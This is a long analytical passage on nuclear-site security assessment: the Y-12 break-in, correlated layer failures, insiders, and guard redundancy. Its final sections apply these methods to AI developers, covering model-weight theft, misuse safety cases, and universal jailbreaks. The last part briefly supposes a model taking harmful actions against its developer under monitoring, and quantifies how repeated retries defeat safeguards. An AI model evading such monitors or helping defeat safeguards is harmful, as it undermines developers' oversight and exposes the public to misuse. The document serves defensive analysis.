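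Diana DeGette, a member of Congress who had attended many hearings on nuclear security, warned in 2013 that the improvements might not last. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that every few years there was an incident, then a strong response, then complaints about excessive oversight, and finally a relaxation of the rules until the next incident. Y-12's record fits this pattern. Podonsky testified that the site had addressed the problems found in the 2008 inspection but that its security had deteriorated again in 2010 and 2011.

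### What the protesters did and didn't test

The protesters never entered the storage building, and they didn't try to. Poneman said that many more layers lay between the fences and the uranium. The break-in therefore doesn't show that a thief could have taken any of it. If those layers would have delayed an attacker long enough, guards first alerted at the wall might still have stopped a theft. The public can't check this, because the delay times are secret.

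The three were also unlike the attackers in a design basis threat, who are well armed, well trained and willing to kill. Rice told POGO that they hadn't expected to get past the first of the inner fences, which they assumed was electrified. They had not found the weakest route by studying the site's defenses, which analysts assume an attacker will do.

The fences probably would not have stopped professionals either, since a trained team could have cut them faster than the three protesters did and set off the same ignored alarms. It is less certain that such a team would have succeeded after that. Explosives at the wall would have been harder to mistake for maintenance, and the guards were trained and equipped for a gunfight. Friedman testified that sharpshooters on the guard force said they might have shot the protesters if they had had a clear view of them. The security failures may therefore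 have saved the protesters' lives, although they would also have helped an armed attacker.

### A bad method or bad inputs?

The break-in can be read as a failure of the method. Y-12 had vulnerability analysts, layered sensors, a large guard force and a favorable review of its alarm system, and the protesters still reached the wall. The usual calculation treats a site's detection probabilities and response times as fixed, but cameras break, patrols change and operators lose patience with false alarms, and an analyst cannot tell from the formula that a figure is out of date.

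On the other reading, the method was sound but Y-12 didn't keep its inputs accurate. The formula for detection includes the probability of correct assessment, so an analyst who had entered a realistic figure for that section of fence would have calculated a low probability of detection. Including the time a guard needed to check an alarm in place of a camera would have lengthened the response time. Podonsky's testimony supports this reading, because he thought the break-in might not have happened if Y-12 had fully corrected the problems inspectors found in 2008 and maintained the corrections.

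The second reading explains the break-in better, because each failure corresponds to a quantity already in the method. The method already accounts for a broken camera making assessment worse, for example. Later inquiries also agreed on the causes. According to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), a 110-page DOE review from September 2012 reinforced the conclusions that others had reached.

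The method is still partly at fault, because a calculation that is correct only on the day of the inspection gives false confidence on every later day. Y-12's analysts were approving compensatory measures without recalculating the protection of the whole area, although they had the information to do so. If they had entered each day's list of broken equipment into a path analysis, they could have seen which section of fence had become the weakest and sent the repair crew there first. They would still have had to measure separately how often tired operators dismissed a real alarm, since an equipment list doesn't include that.

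## Checking whether the layers can fail together

At Y-12, alarms from all three fences went to people who expected another false alarm, so the three fences gave little more protection than one. The usual formula for P(I) can hide this weakness because it multiplies the chances that each layer fails to detect the attacker, which is correct only if one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

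### Five layers and one control room

Suppose an attacker at an invented site has to cross five layers, all of them early enough for the guards to respond. Each layer's sensor detects 97% of intruders, and operators act on half of the alarms. A layer therefore produces an effective alarm with a probability of 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485 and fails with a probability of 0.515. If the layers fail independently, the chance of at least one effective alarm is

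1 − 0.515⁵ = 0.964

Now suppose one control room handles all five alarms. Its operators are alert on half of all nights and ignore everything on the other half. They still act on half of the alarms overall, but the chance of an effective alarm is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.03⁵) ≈ 0.5

Adding layers can't raise this above 0.5, because on a bad night nobody acts on any alarm. Real operators are probably somewhere in between, so the table includes a third case, in which they act on 90% of alarms on good nights and 10% on bad ones.

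| Number of layers | Independent | Good and bad nights | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.964 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.500 |

Testers who cross one layer per night will measure the 48.5% in the first row in all three cases, so they cannot tell from their results which column applies.

The best upgrade also depends on the column. In the all-or-nothing case, perfect sensors would barely raise the result, while making the operators alert on 60% of nights would raise it to 0.6.

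### What layers can share

Safety engineers have studied shared failures for decades. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) reviewed cases from the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that analysts generally had difficulty estimating the effect of these failures. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into two types. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a burning pump sets fire to the one beside it. In the other type, something outside causes both failures, as when a power cut stops two pumps at once. An attacker can deliberately cause either type.

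Shared equipment, power and staff are the easiest causes of joint failure to find, because they appear on drawings and duty rosters. Two sensors may use the same cable, or the same technician may maintain both. Two devices of the same model can also share a weakness without any physical connection, since an attacker who can defeat one can defeat the other. *A Rubicon*, a Hoover Institution essay on computer security, claims that redundancy stops cascades that start with random faults but worsens those that an intelligent opponent starts. This is a fair warning about identical copies but too strong as a general rule, because a second sensor of a different type can still catch an intruder who knows how to beat the first.

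Layers can fail together when the people in them share a belief, which won't appear on any site drawing. Two operators in separate rooms are poor backups for each other if both expect the next alarm to be caused by an animal. People also take cues from each other, and may conclude that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of employees who sabotaged computer systems. Of these employees, 97% had already worried a colleague or supervisor, and their organizations had ignored the signs. The study looked only at people who went on to attack, so it can't show how many harmless employees cause the same worries. But it does suggest that observant colleagues don't each provide an independent chance of a report.

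An attacker can also pick a moment when several layers are weak. In the mid-2000s Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, visited a Russian institute where people leaving the vault walked through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. A building next door made medical isotopes, and its releases on Thursdays set off the American detector. The staff therefore switched that detector off on Thursdays and relied on the less sensitive Russian one, and everyone who worked there knew this.

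Suppose, with invented figures, that the American detector catches 90% of thieves and the Russian one catches 50%. If they fail independently, together they catch 95%. If only the Russian detector works on Thursdays, the average over a five-day week is 86%, but a thief who knows about Thursdays can choose that day and face only a 50% chance of being caught.

### Insiders

An insider can be a shared cause of failure in several layers at once. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2008), which the agency revised in 2020, names three advantages that an insider has over an outsider. Access lets the insider walk through doors that would delay anyone else. Authority lets the insider give orders, approve exceptions or switch equipment off. Knowledge tells the insider which alarms work and when the shift changes. (Analysts can ask about the same three things when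 the insider is an AI model.)

An analyst can assess the insider threat by taking each job at the site and crossing out every layer that its holder could pass, disable or vouch for. The remaining layers are the site's protection against that person. A vault custodian might face only the exit search and the material records, and an alarm technician might face no sensors. Guards need the same analysis, since Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

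Delay matters much less against an insider than against an outsider, as the case of Leonid Smirnov shows. Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, his job included weighing, recording and handing out highly enriched uranium. Over roughly five months in 1992 he took about 1.5 kilograms of it, around 50 grams at a time, while his colleagues were out smoking. PBS reports that he wanted to buy a stove and a refrigerator, and that he kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony.

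Thicker doors would not have helped, because Smirnov was allowed through them, and none of his roughly thirty small thefts set off an alarm that would have started a response.

The checks had the same blind spot at each of Smirnov's thirty thefts, so the thefts were not thirty independent chances to catch him. If they had been, with a 5% risk of discovery each time, the chance of catching him at least once would have been 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, which uses another first name for him, says that there were no detectors at the doors and that laboratory rules allowed for a certain percentage of "irretrievable loss" in processing. If the real losses were below the allowance, he could take the difference and the accounts would still balance.

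Material accounting is supposed to catch this kind of theft. At regular intervals the site compares what it should have with what it measures:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 30 grams a month, and the site investigates any month in which more than 90 grams, or three standard deviations, appear to be missing. An insider who takes 50 grams a month will usually stay under that limit. If the site also adds up the monthly results, and the errors are independent, the total error after four months has a standard deviation of only 60 grams. The insider has taken 200 grams by then, which exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit of 180.

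Material accounting works as a separate layer only if the insider doesn't control the measurements. At Luch, the person who stole the uranium also weighed it, so accounting and custody failed together. Having someone else weigh the uranium on a different scale would have separated the two.

The two-person rule addresses the same problem by requiring two authorized people to be present for a sensitive task. If one person in a hundred would help a thief, and people decide independently, both members of a pair would help only one time in ten thousand. In 2004, the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Once a gang has decided to coerce one manager,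 the chance that it will coerce the other is much higher than one in a hundred.

Insiders can also team up without coercion. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the same database, and in 1998 a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a large Russian weapons facility. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

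A site can make conspiracy harder by choosing the pairs at random. Suppose 50 people may enter a vault and two of them are conspirators. If staff choose their own partners, the two can go in together tomorrow. If a computer draws one random pair each working day, the chance that it draws those two is 1 in 1,225. The chance that they are paired at least once is about 18% over a year of 250 working days and about 64% over five years. Random pairing delays the conspirators, and somebody may notice something in the meantime, but they will probably be paired if they wait long enough.

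### Attacks through the computers

Alarms, locks and cameras increasingly depend on computer networks, so someone who breaks into a network may be able to disable several layers before anyone reaches the fence. Gordon and Wyss (2005), both at Sandia, tested two ways of including this risk in a site's P(E) in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*.

Gordon and Wyss's hypothetical facility had a fence, a portal and a vault, with two computer networks controlling some of the sensors and barriers. The attacker could ignore the networks or first break into one or both. They assumed that the attacker would know whether the intrusion had worked, and that a successful one would completely defeat every device on that network. They also assumed that guards who arrived in time would always win, so P(E) was the same as P(I), which they calculated with EASI.

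The first method, called the bounding analysis approach, scores each kind of attack separately:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − P(physical)) × (1 − P(network))

P(network) is the chance that the network resists the intrusion, and P(physical) is the site's score with all of that network's devices removed. The attacker's best plan is the option with the lowest P(E), with the purely physical attack included among the options.

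The second method, the expected value approach, multiplies each device's detection probability and delay by P(network) and runs EASI once. In one example, the first network has a 25% chance of resisting attack. It controls the fence, which has a 30% chance of detecting an intruder and takes one minute to cross. The analyst enters a detection probability of 7.5% and a delay of fifteen seconds. No attacker would face a fence with those values, because the attack on the network either succeeds and removes all of the fence's protection or fails and removes none.

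Gordon and Wyss preferred the first method because it follows the attacker's best path and shows when that path changes. Breaking into the network was the best plan only if the network was weak and controlled important devices. If the physical detection was poor everywhere, a purely physical attack worked better. The averaging method can't show this change, because multiplying by P(network) always makes the site look weaker than it is against a purely physical attack. It also doesn't show what happens when a single device is lost, so a site can't use it to decide which devices most need protection.

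The weakest route at the invented site with a gate and a wall has a P(I) of 0.70, because the gate sensor detects 40% of intruders and the wall sensor detects 50%. Suppose one network controls every sensor except the vault's, which goes off too late to matter. An intruder who takes over the network is then certain to succeed, so the attack through the computers succeeds with probability P(network).

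| P(network) | Best-path method | Averaging method | Attacker who carries on after a failed intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Under the best-path method, the attacker no longer chooses the network once it resists more than 70% of intrusions, so a site past that threshold should spend its money on the gate and the wall.

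The last column shows a weakness in the preferred best-path method, whose formula counts a failed intrusion as a success for the site. That is reasonable if the attempt raises an alarm or makes the attacker give up. If nobody notices the attempt, the attacker can still go through the gate and the wall, which makes P(E) equal to 0.70 × P(network). The averaging method comes close to this figure, so it is less arbitrary than it looks. Its result is still slightly too high, because it treats the gate sensor and the wall sensor as if disabling each one took a separate intrusion. An assessor can keep the best-path method and add a path for an attacker who continues after an unnoticed failed intrusion.

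### Can more guards mean less security?

After September 11, many experts urged nuclear sites to hire more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave three reasons why this could make the sites less secure.

The first is that an added component can bring a new way for everything to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of a jet on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose the plane can fly on one engine and each engine fails on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The chance of a crash falls from 10% with one engine to 8.2% with two, then rises to 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four.

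A traitor among the guards is the equivalent of an engine fire. If each guard has a 1 in 500 chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one is about 10% in a force of 50 and 18% in a force of 100. In 1984 the Indian government strengthened Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security after death threats. Two of her own guards, one of them newly added, then conspired to kill her.

Sagan's second reason is shirking. Unlike engines, guards know about each other, and each may leave an alarm to somebody else. The third is overcompensation: people who feel protected take more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its rockets. Four managers at the company that made the rocket had wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that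 the joint had a backup ring. Others blame the decision on pressure to launch, or on NASA's rules about what counted as evidence. Whichever explanation is right, the managers treated the two rings as independent, although the cold stiffened both.

Bunn (2004) replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted that guards are not interchangeable and added that a site expanding its force in a hurry may rely on overtime, cut training or skimp on background checks. Interviews suggested that some American plants were doing all of this. But he pointed out that the size of the effects Sagan described depends on numbers nobody has measured.

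Bunn varied Sagan's model of shirking to show how much its assumptions matter. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. He also tried a model in which a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each additional guard makes everyone 1.2 times as effective until the force reaches ten. The table follows his rules and assumes, as his curves appear to, that the force succeeds if any one guard does.

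| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Guards help each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The first column can't be right for real sites, because many employ far more than six guards, and those guards presumably provide some protection. The other three are plausible, and they imply different decisions for a site with four guards that is considering hiring two more.

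Bunn also argued that having more guards can help in ways that Sagan left out. Guards will probably fight if they expect to win, but may run if they expect to lose. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on its own critical tasks, and it can survive a traitor. In the simple gunfight model used earlier for P(N), five guards beat three attackers 89% of the time. If one of the five changes sides, the fight is four against four and the guards' chance falls to 50%. With twenty guards, one traitor hardly changes the result.

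Other replies questioned the comparison itself. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. George Apostolakis, an expert on nuclear risk, doubted that an extra guard counts as redundancy, because a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. That objection also applies to the formula behind the table.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer model of all three mechanisms, in which officials respond to every shortfall in security by hiring more guards. Traitors made this policy backfire. Security rose at first but fell before reaching the target, so officials hired even more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the traitor problem worse. Overcompensation didn't backfire by itself but left the site more exposed to the other problems. The main result follows largely from the assumption that the site's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed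 as their number grows. A site could therefore avoid much of the problem by expanding vetting and supervision along with the guard force.

Sagan's argument is best read as a reason to check what new guards would have in common with the existing ones, but it doesn't show that any particular site has too many guards. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to measure how performance changes with the size of the guard force, which would settle more than another model could.

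### Defending against an attacker who watches

An attacker who studies a site can learn its routine as well as its layout. Defenders can use game theory to choose a routine that remains useful after the attacker has learned it.

Suppose a site has one patrol and two storerooms. A theft from room A would do 10 units of harm and a theft from room B would do 4. The patrol always stops a thief in the room it is guarding and never stops one in the other. The thief has watched for months and knows the patrol's plan, but can't see which room it is guarding on the night of the theft.

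| Patrol's plan | Thief's best choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | B | 4 |
| Alternate between A and B | A, on B's night | 10 |
| Toss a coin each night | A | 5 |
| Guard A with probability 5/7, B with probability 2/7 | Either | 2.9 |

The last plan makes both rooms equally attractive. If p is the chance of guarding A, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) for a theft from A and 4 × p for one from B, and the two are equal when p is 5/7. This cuts the site's expected harm by more than a quarter compared with the best fixed plan, without hiring anyone. The saving depends on the choice of p, since choosing the room by coin toss is worse than always guarding room A.

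Randomizing works only if the attacker must commit before seeing the outcome. If the Russian institute had been able to move its isotope work to a random day each week, a thief who had to plan ahead would have faced the 86% average from the invented figures. But an employee who could see that the American detector was off could wait for that day and face 50% again.

Hsain and Almuhammadi study the opposite case, a computer network in which the attacker and the defender take turns and both see everything. In such games the defender gains nothing by randomizing, so their formal check only has to look for a fixed set of safe responses. They also prove that forbidding the attacker some moves never hurts the defender. A guarantee from this kind of check therefore depends on the list of allowed moves, just as a site's score depends on its design basis threat. If the list leaves out a move that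 disables two defenses at once, the guarantee doesn't cover that move.

### Checks an assessor can run

An assessor can look for shared failures without new software. The assessor first lists what each pair of layers has in common: power, cables, computers, sensor type, maintenance staff, operators, guards, and any assumptions people make about both. The assessor then removes one shared item at a time and recalculates.

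A hypothetical route has three timely sensors, on the fence, the door and the vault, which detect 80%, 90% and 95% of intruders. The fence and door sensors share a power supply, the door and vault sensors are the same model, and all three report to one alarm computer.

| What the assessor removes | Sensors lost | Chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.999 |
| Shared power supply | Fence and door | 0.95 |
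| Shared sensor model | Door and vault | 0.80 |
| Alarm computer | All three | 0 |

Giving the fence sensor a separate alarm link, with its own computer and operator, would raise the last figure from 0 to 0.80, while adding a fourth sensor to the existing computer would leave it at 0.

The assessor should also ask who could cause each loss or find out about it. If the alarm computer is down for one hour in a hundred, an attack at a random time has about a 0.99 chance of being detected. Somebody who can crash the computer, or who hears about an outage from a friend in maintenance, can attack when that chance is zero. After each removal, the assessor should search the whole diagram again. The same procedure works for insiders if the assessor removes everything that one job controls.

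Shared habits and beliefs are harder to list, so the assessor has to test for them. Testers can cross two layers on the same night without warning the operators, with precautions so that nobody gets shot. At the site with five layers, both alarms would go unanswered on about 5 nights out of 20 if the operators handled each one independently, and on about 10 if they were inattentive on half of all nights. Twenty nights are too few to settle a close case, but a site that tests one alarm at a time could do so for years without learning whether the operators tend to miss both on the same night.

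## Applying the method to AI safeguards

AI developers have three security problems, which resemble the nuclear ones to different degrees. Somebody might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it. A user might get the model to help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Or the model itself might do something harmful while it works for its developer or a customer.

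| | Theft of weights | Misuse by users | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hackers, spies or employees | A user who wants dangerous help | The model, using access that people gave it |
| Target | A complete copy of the weights | Enough answers to carry out a plan | Computers and data within its reach, including its own controls |
| Path | Getting in, reaching the weights, copying them out | A series of requests, perhaps from several accounts | A series of commands |
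| Detection | Staff confirm an alert about unusual access or copying | Software flags a request or an answer | A monitor flags an action or the reasoning behind it |
| Delay | Limits on how fast data can leave | Time lost to refusals and bans | Holding risky actions until somebody approves them |
| Response | Cut the connection and cancel access | Ban the user, fix the weakness or restrict the model | Stop the model, cancel its access and undo the damage |

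A single score for all three would mean little, because a defense against one may do nothing against another. But theft can also lead to misuse, because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's monitors and bans.

### Stealing the weights

Theft of model weights is the closest match to the nuclear problem, because the weights are in known places and the theft isn't complete until a copy has left.

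RAND, an American research organization, published the best-known description of the attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five categories by the size of the operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, use the same five:

| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
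| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group on an ordinary operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top cyber power on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND then defined five security levels. A system at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in category 3. The categories serve much the same purpose as a design basis threat (DBT), with the advantage that their numbers are public. Category 3 includes both the syndicate and the insider because RAND thought that robust protection against either would take a similar investment. A nuclear DBT usually combines outsiders with inside help. A developer that planned for the syndicate and the insider separately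 could overlook a syndicate that recruits an engineer, although RAND does list bribery as a method of attack.

RAND listed 38 attack methods, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. It warned that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in protection against another. For example, strong protection for one copy of the weights won't help if somebody has left a second, poorly protected copy on another machine. Nuclear analysts score a site by its weakest path for the same reason.

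RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each category of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. It did not calculate P(I). Each rating is for a single operation, and RAND noted that the odds of a success rise with the number of attempts. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 category 4 operations a year. If ten of them targeted the same developer and each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%.

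For each level, RAND also listed the measures a system would probably need. The lists include two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Extra layers add little protection if they all depend on the same login system, because one failure there can defeat them all. A developer could install everything on the level 3 list without showing that a category 3 attacker would fail, just as a nuclear site can pass a checklist and still be easy to attack. RAND said the lists should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. It considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

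Some of RAND's measures add delay. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. Large models take up terabytes, so a low limit can make copying them very slow. For example, a hypothetical model might take up two terabytes, and its developer might need 12 hours to confirm an alert and cut the connection.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights |
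|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |

With the first limit, an alert when copying starts comes far too late, so the developer has to detect the intruder earlier. With the second, an alert is timely if it comes within the first 43 hours of copying. Some experts told RAND that such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate use. The limits also don't stop a thief from walking out with a storage device.

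Unlike uranium, model weights can be stolen by copying them and leaving the original in place. Material accounting would never show a loss, and the developer can't be sure of recovering every copy. Containment can still protect weights, but pursuing the thief afterward probably can't.

Delay is even less useful for protecting the ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable training technique can leak in a short conversation. They therefore recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it.

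Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. A route map that showed only ways to the weights would omit this method, called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling leading American models.

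### What developers and governments have adopted

Developers have voluntarily adopted parts of RAND's approach. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists RAND's 2024 report among the standards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on in their security frameworks. The frameworks differed in how they assessed a model's abilities and when they required more security. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state operations aimed specifically at the company.

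Reported security reviews suggest that this is still roughly the limit. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the same report placed both below that level.

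These companies therefore can't reliably stop state hackers, which raises the same question as attackers beyond a nuclear DBT. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies are trying to improve their own defenses, partly by hiring from American intelligence agencies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. RAND also expected level 5 to require help from the national security community. That help would have to come before or during a theft, because an agency couldn't undo the copying afterward.

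Some governments have begun to require developers to protect model weights. Illinois passed a law in July 2026, effective January 2027, that requires large developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Technical proposals are at an earlier stage. The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard that would let weights run only on approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

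Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in the security rules of other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such rules work poorly if the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties are weak.

The evidence on compliance checks is the most useful here. The Department of Defense used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they hadn't consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked basic ones such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Health regulators also found widespread violations once they stopped relying on self-assessments.

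Government oversight can also lapse or become outdated. Congress let the authority for the chemical security program expire in 2023, so nobody can enforce its rules. Before that, the program had gone more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance. If an AI regulator updated its assumed attacker that slowly, the safeguards it required would be designed for the wrong attacker.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI, ranging from self-regulation to binding government standards that cover state attackers and include government-run penetration tests. They expect the binding standards to give the most security and impose the highest costs. This is their judgment, because public data on how well the existing systems work were too limited to show which gives the best security.

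### Slowing down a misuser

Analysts of AI misuse begin much as the IAEA does with sabotage, by asking whether an adversary's complete success would matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In the first kind, the developer shows that the model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards. If the model can give such help, the developer needs the second kind, which depends on the safeguards working.

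Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an example of the second kind for an invented developer. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The attacker in their case is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and the case does not cover a state or a well-funded group.

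The developer's safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers (programs that label requests and answers as harmful or harmless) and account bans. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A red team (people hired to defeat the safeguards) then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer records how many useful answers each member gets and how long it takes. The red team should be more skilled than the novices, earn large rewards for success and have no financial stake in the developer.

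Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. It tells red-team members when they would have lost their accounts and adds the delay to their scores. A second team measures the delay by trying to get new accounts.

The result is a curve showing how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. Clymer and colleagues put it into what they call an uplift model. Suppose a novice's plan needs r requests, and without safeguards the novice would make Q of them a day. If the safeguards add E(r) days, then

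p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days. The novice has the same chance as before but reaches it later. If a plan needs 60 requests at three a day, and evading the safeguards adds 25 days, the novice needs 45 days to get as far as 20 days would have taken without them.

The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this with the safeguarded model and again with no model at all. The difference is the harm the model adds.

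In this invented example, the safeguards make everything take twice as long:

| Time a person will spend | Share of people | Success with no model | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

The unguarded model adds 2.5 percentage points to the average chance of success, and the safeguarded one adds 0.5. The safeguards remove four-fifths of the added risk even though a patient user can eventually get every answer.

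This resembles delay at a nuclear site, but here delay can work without guards, because people give up. Nuclear analysts mostly leave deterrence out of their calculations. Clymer and colleagues include it, so they have to rely on experts' estimates of how long people will persist. The result can be sensitive to these estimates. If 20% of people in the example would spend six months and only 50% would stop after one month, the safeguarded model would add 0.7 points instead of 0.5.

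The safety case also compares the time adversaries need to cause harm with the time the developer needs to respond. Somebody may discover a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer almost anything. In its illustrative simulation, risk passes the acceptable limit three months after the discovery, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. The developer promises to correct the problem within a month, by restricting access to the model if necessary.

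If the developer needs the full month after discovering the jailbreak, the critical detection point is two months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that first hears of it in the tenth week will be late. The one-month promise is arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the inputs. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for harms a user could cause within days, and they leave that problem open.

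They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes, for instance, that news of a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* reasonably presents the work as one possible way to connect test results to decisions about releasing a model. The model's main advantage over a simple pass rate is that critics can see which number to dispute.

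### Where the transfer breaks down

A nuclear analyst can walk around a building and map its doors, but engineers change software every day, and each new tool or supplier can open another way in. RAND assumed that attackers had methods its experts didn't know about, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their own longer list isn't exhaustive either. For misuse, the routes include every possible conversation with the model.

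As with a nuclear site, a score from an incomplete map is at best an upper limit. Developers can put protection close to the target, as the operators of a nuclear site would if their drawings were unreliable. A limit on outgoing data applies to every thief who uses the network, however they got in. Similarly, developers can use a classifier to check the model's answers without knowing in advance how a user will ask.

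AI can shorten the delay in a computer attack, because much of that delay is the time people need to study a system and write software. Suppose a team needs 20 hours after the first alert to reach the weights, and the defenders need six to respond. If AI makes the attackers five times as fast, they need only four hours, and the defenders respond two hours too late. More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that there is only a short period to prepare for AI-assisted attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*, 2026). Defenders can automate too, but not every response gets faster, since a manager may still have to approve shutting down a service that customers rely on. Delays that don't depend on how fast the attacker works, such as a cap on outgoing data or a compulsory waiting period,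 should shrink less.

An attacker who finds a working method can also share it with others. Suppose 100 people are independently looking for a universal jailbreak, and each has a 1% chance of finding one in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds that month is about 63%. If that person publishes the jailbreak, the other 99 can use it too. Someone who finds a hole in a nuclear site's fence can also publish its location, but each attacker still has to go there and get past the guards.

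The cost of failure may be the biggest difference. An intruder who fails at a nuclear site will probably end up in prison or dead. A user whose request is blocked may be able to try again a minute later. If a safeguard catches each try with probability 0.9, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

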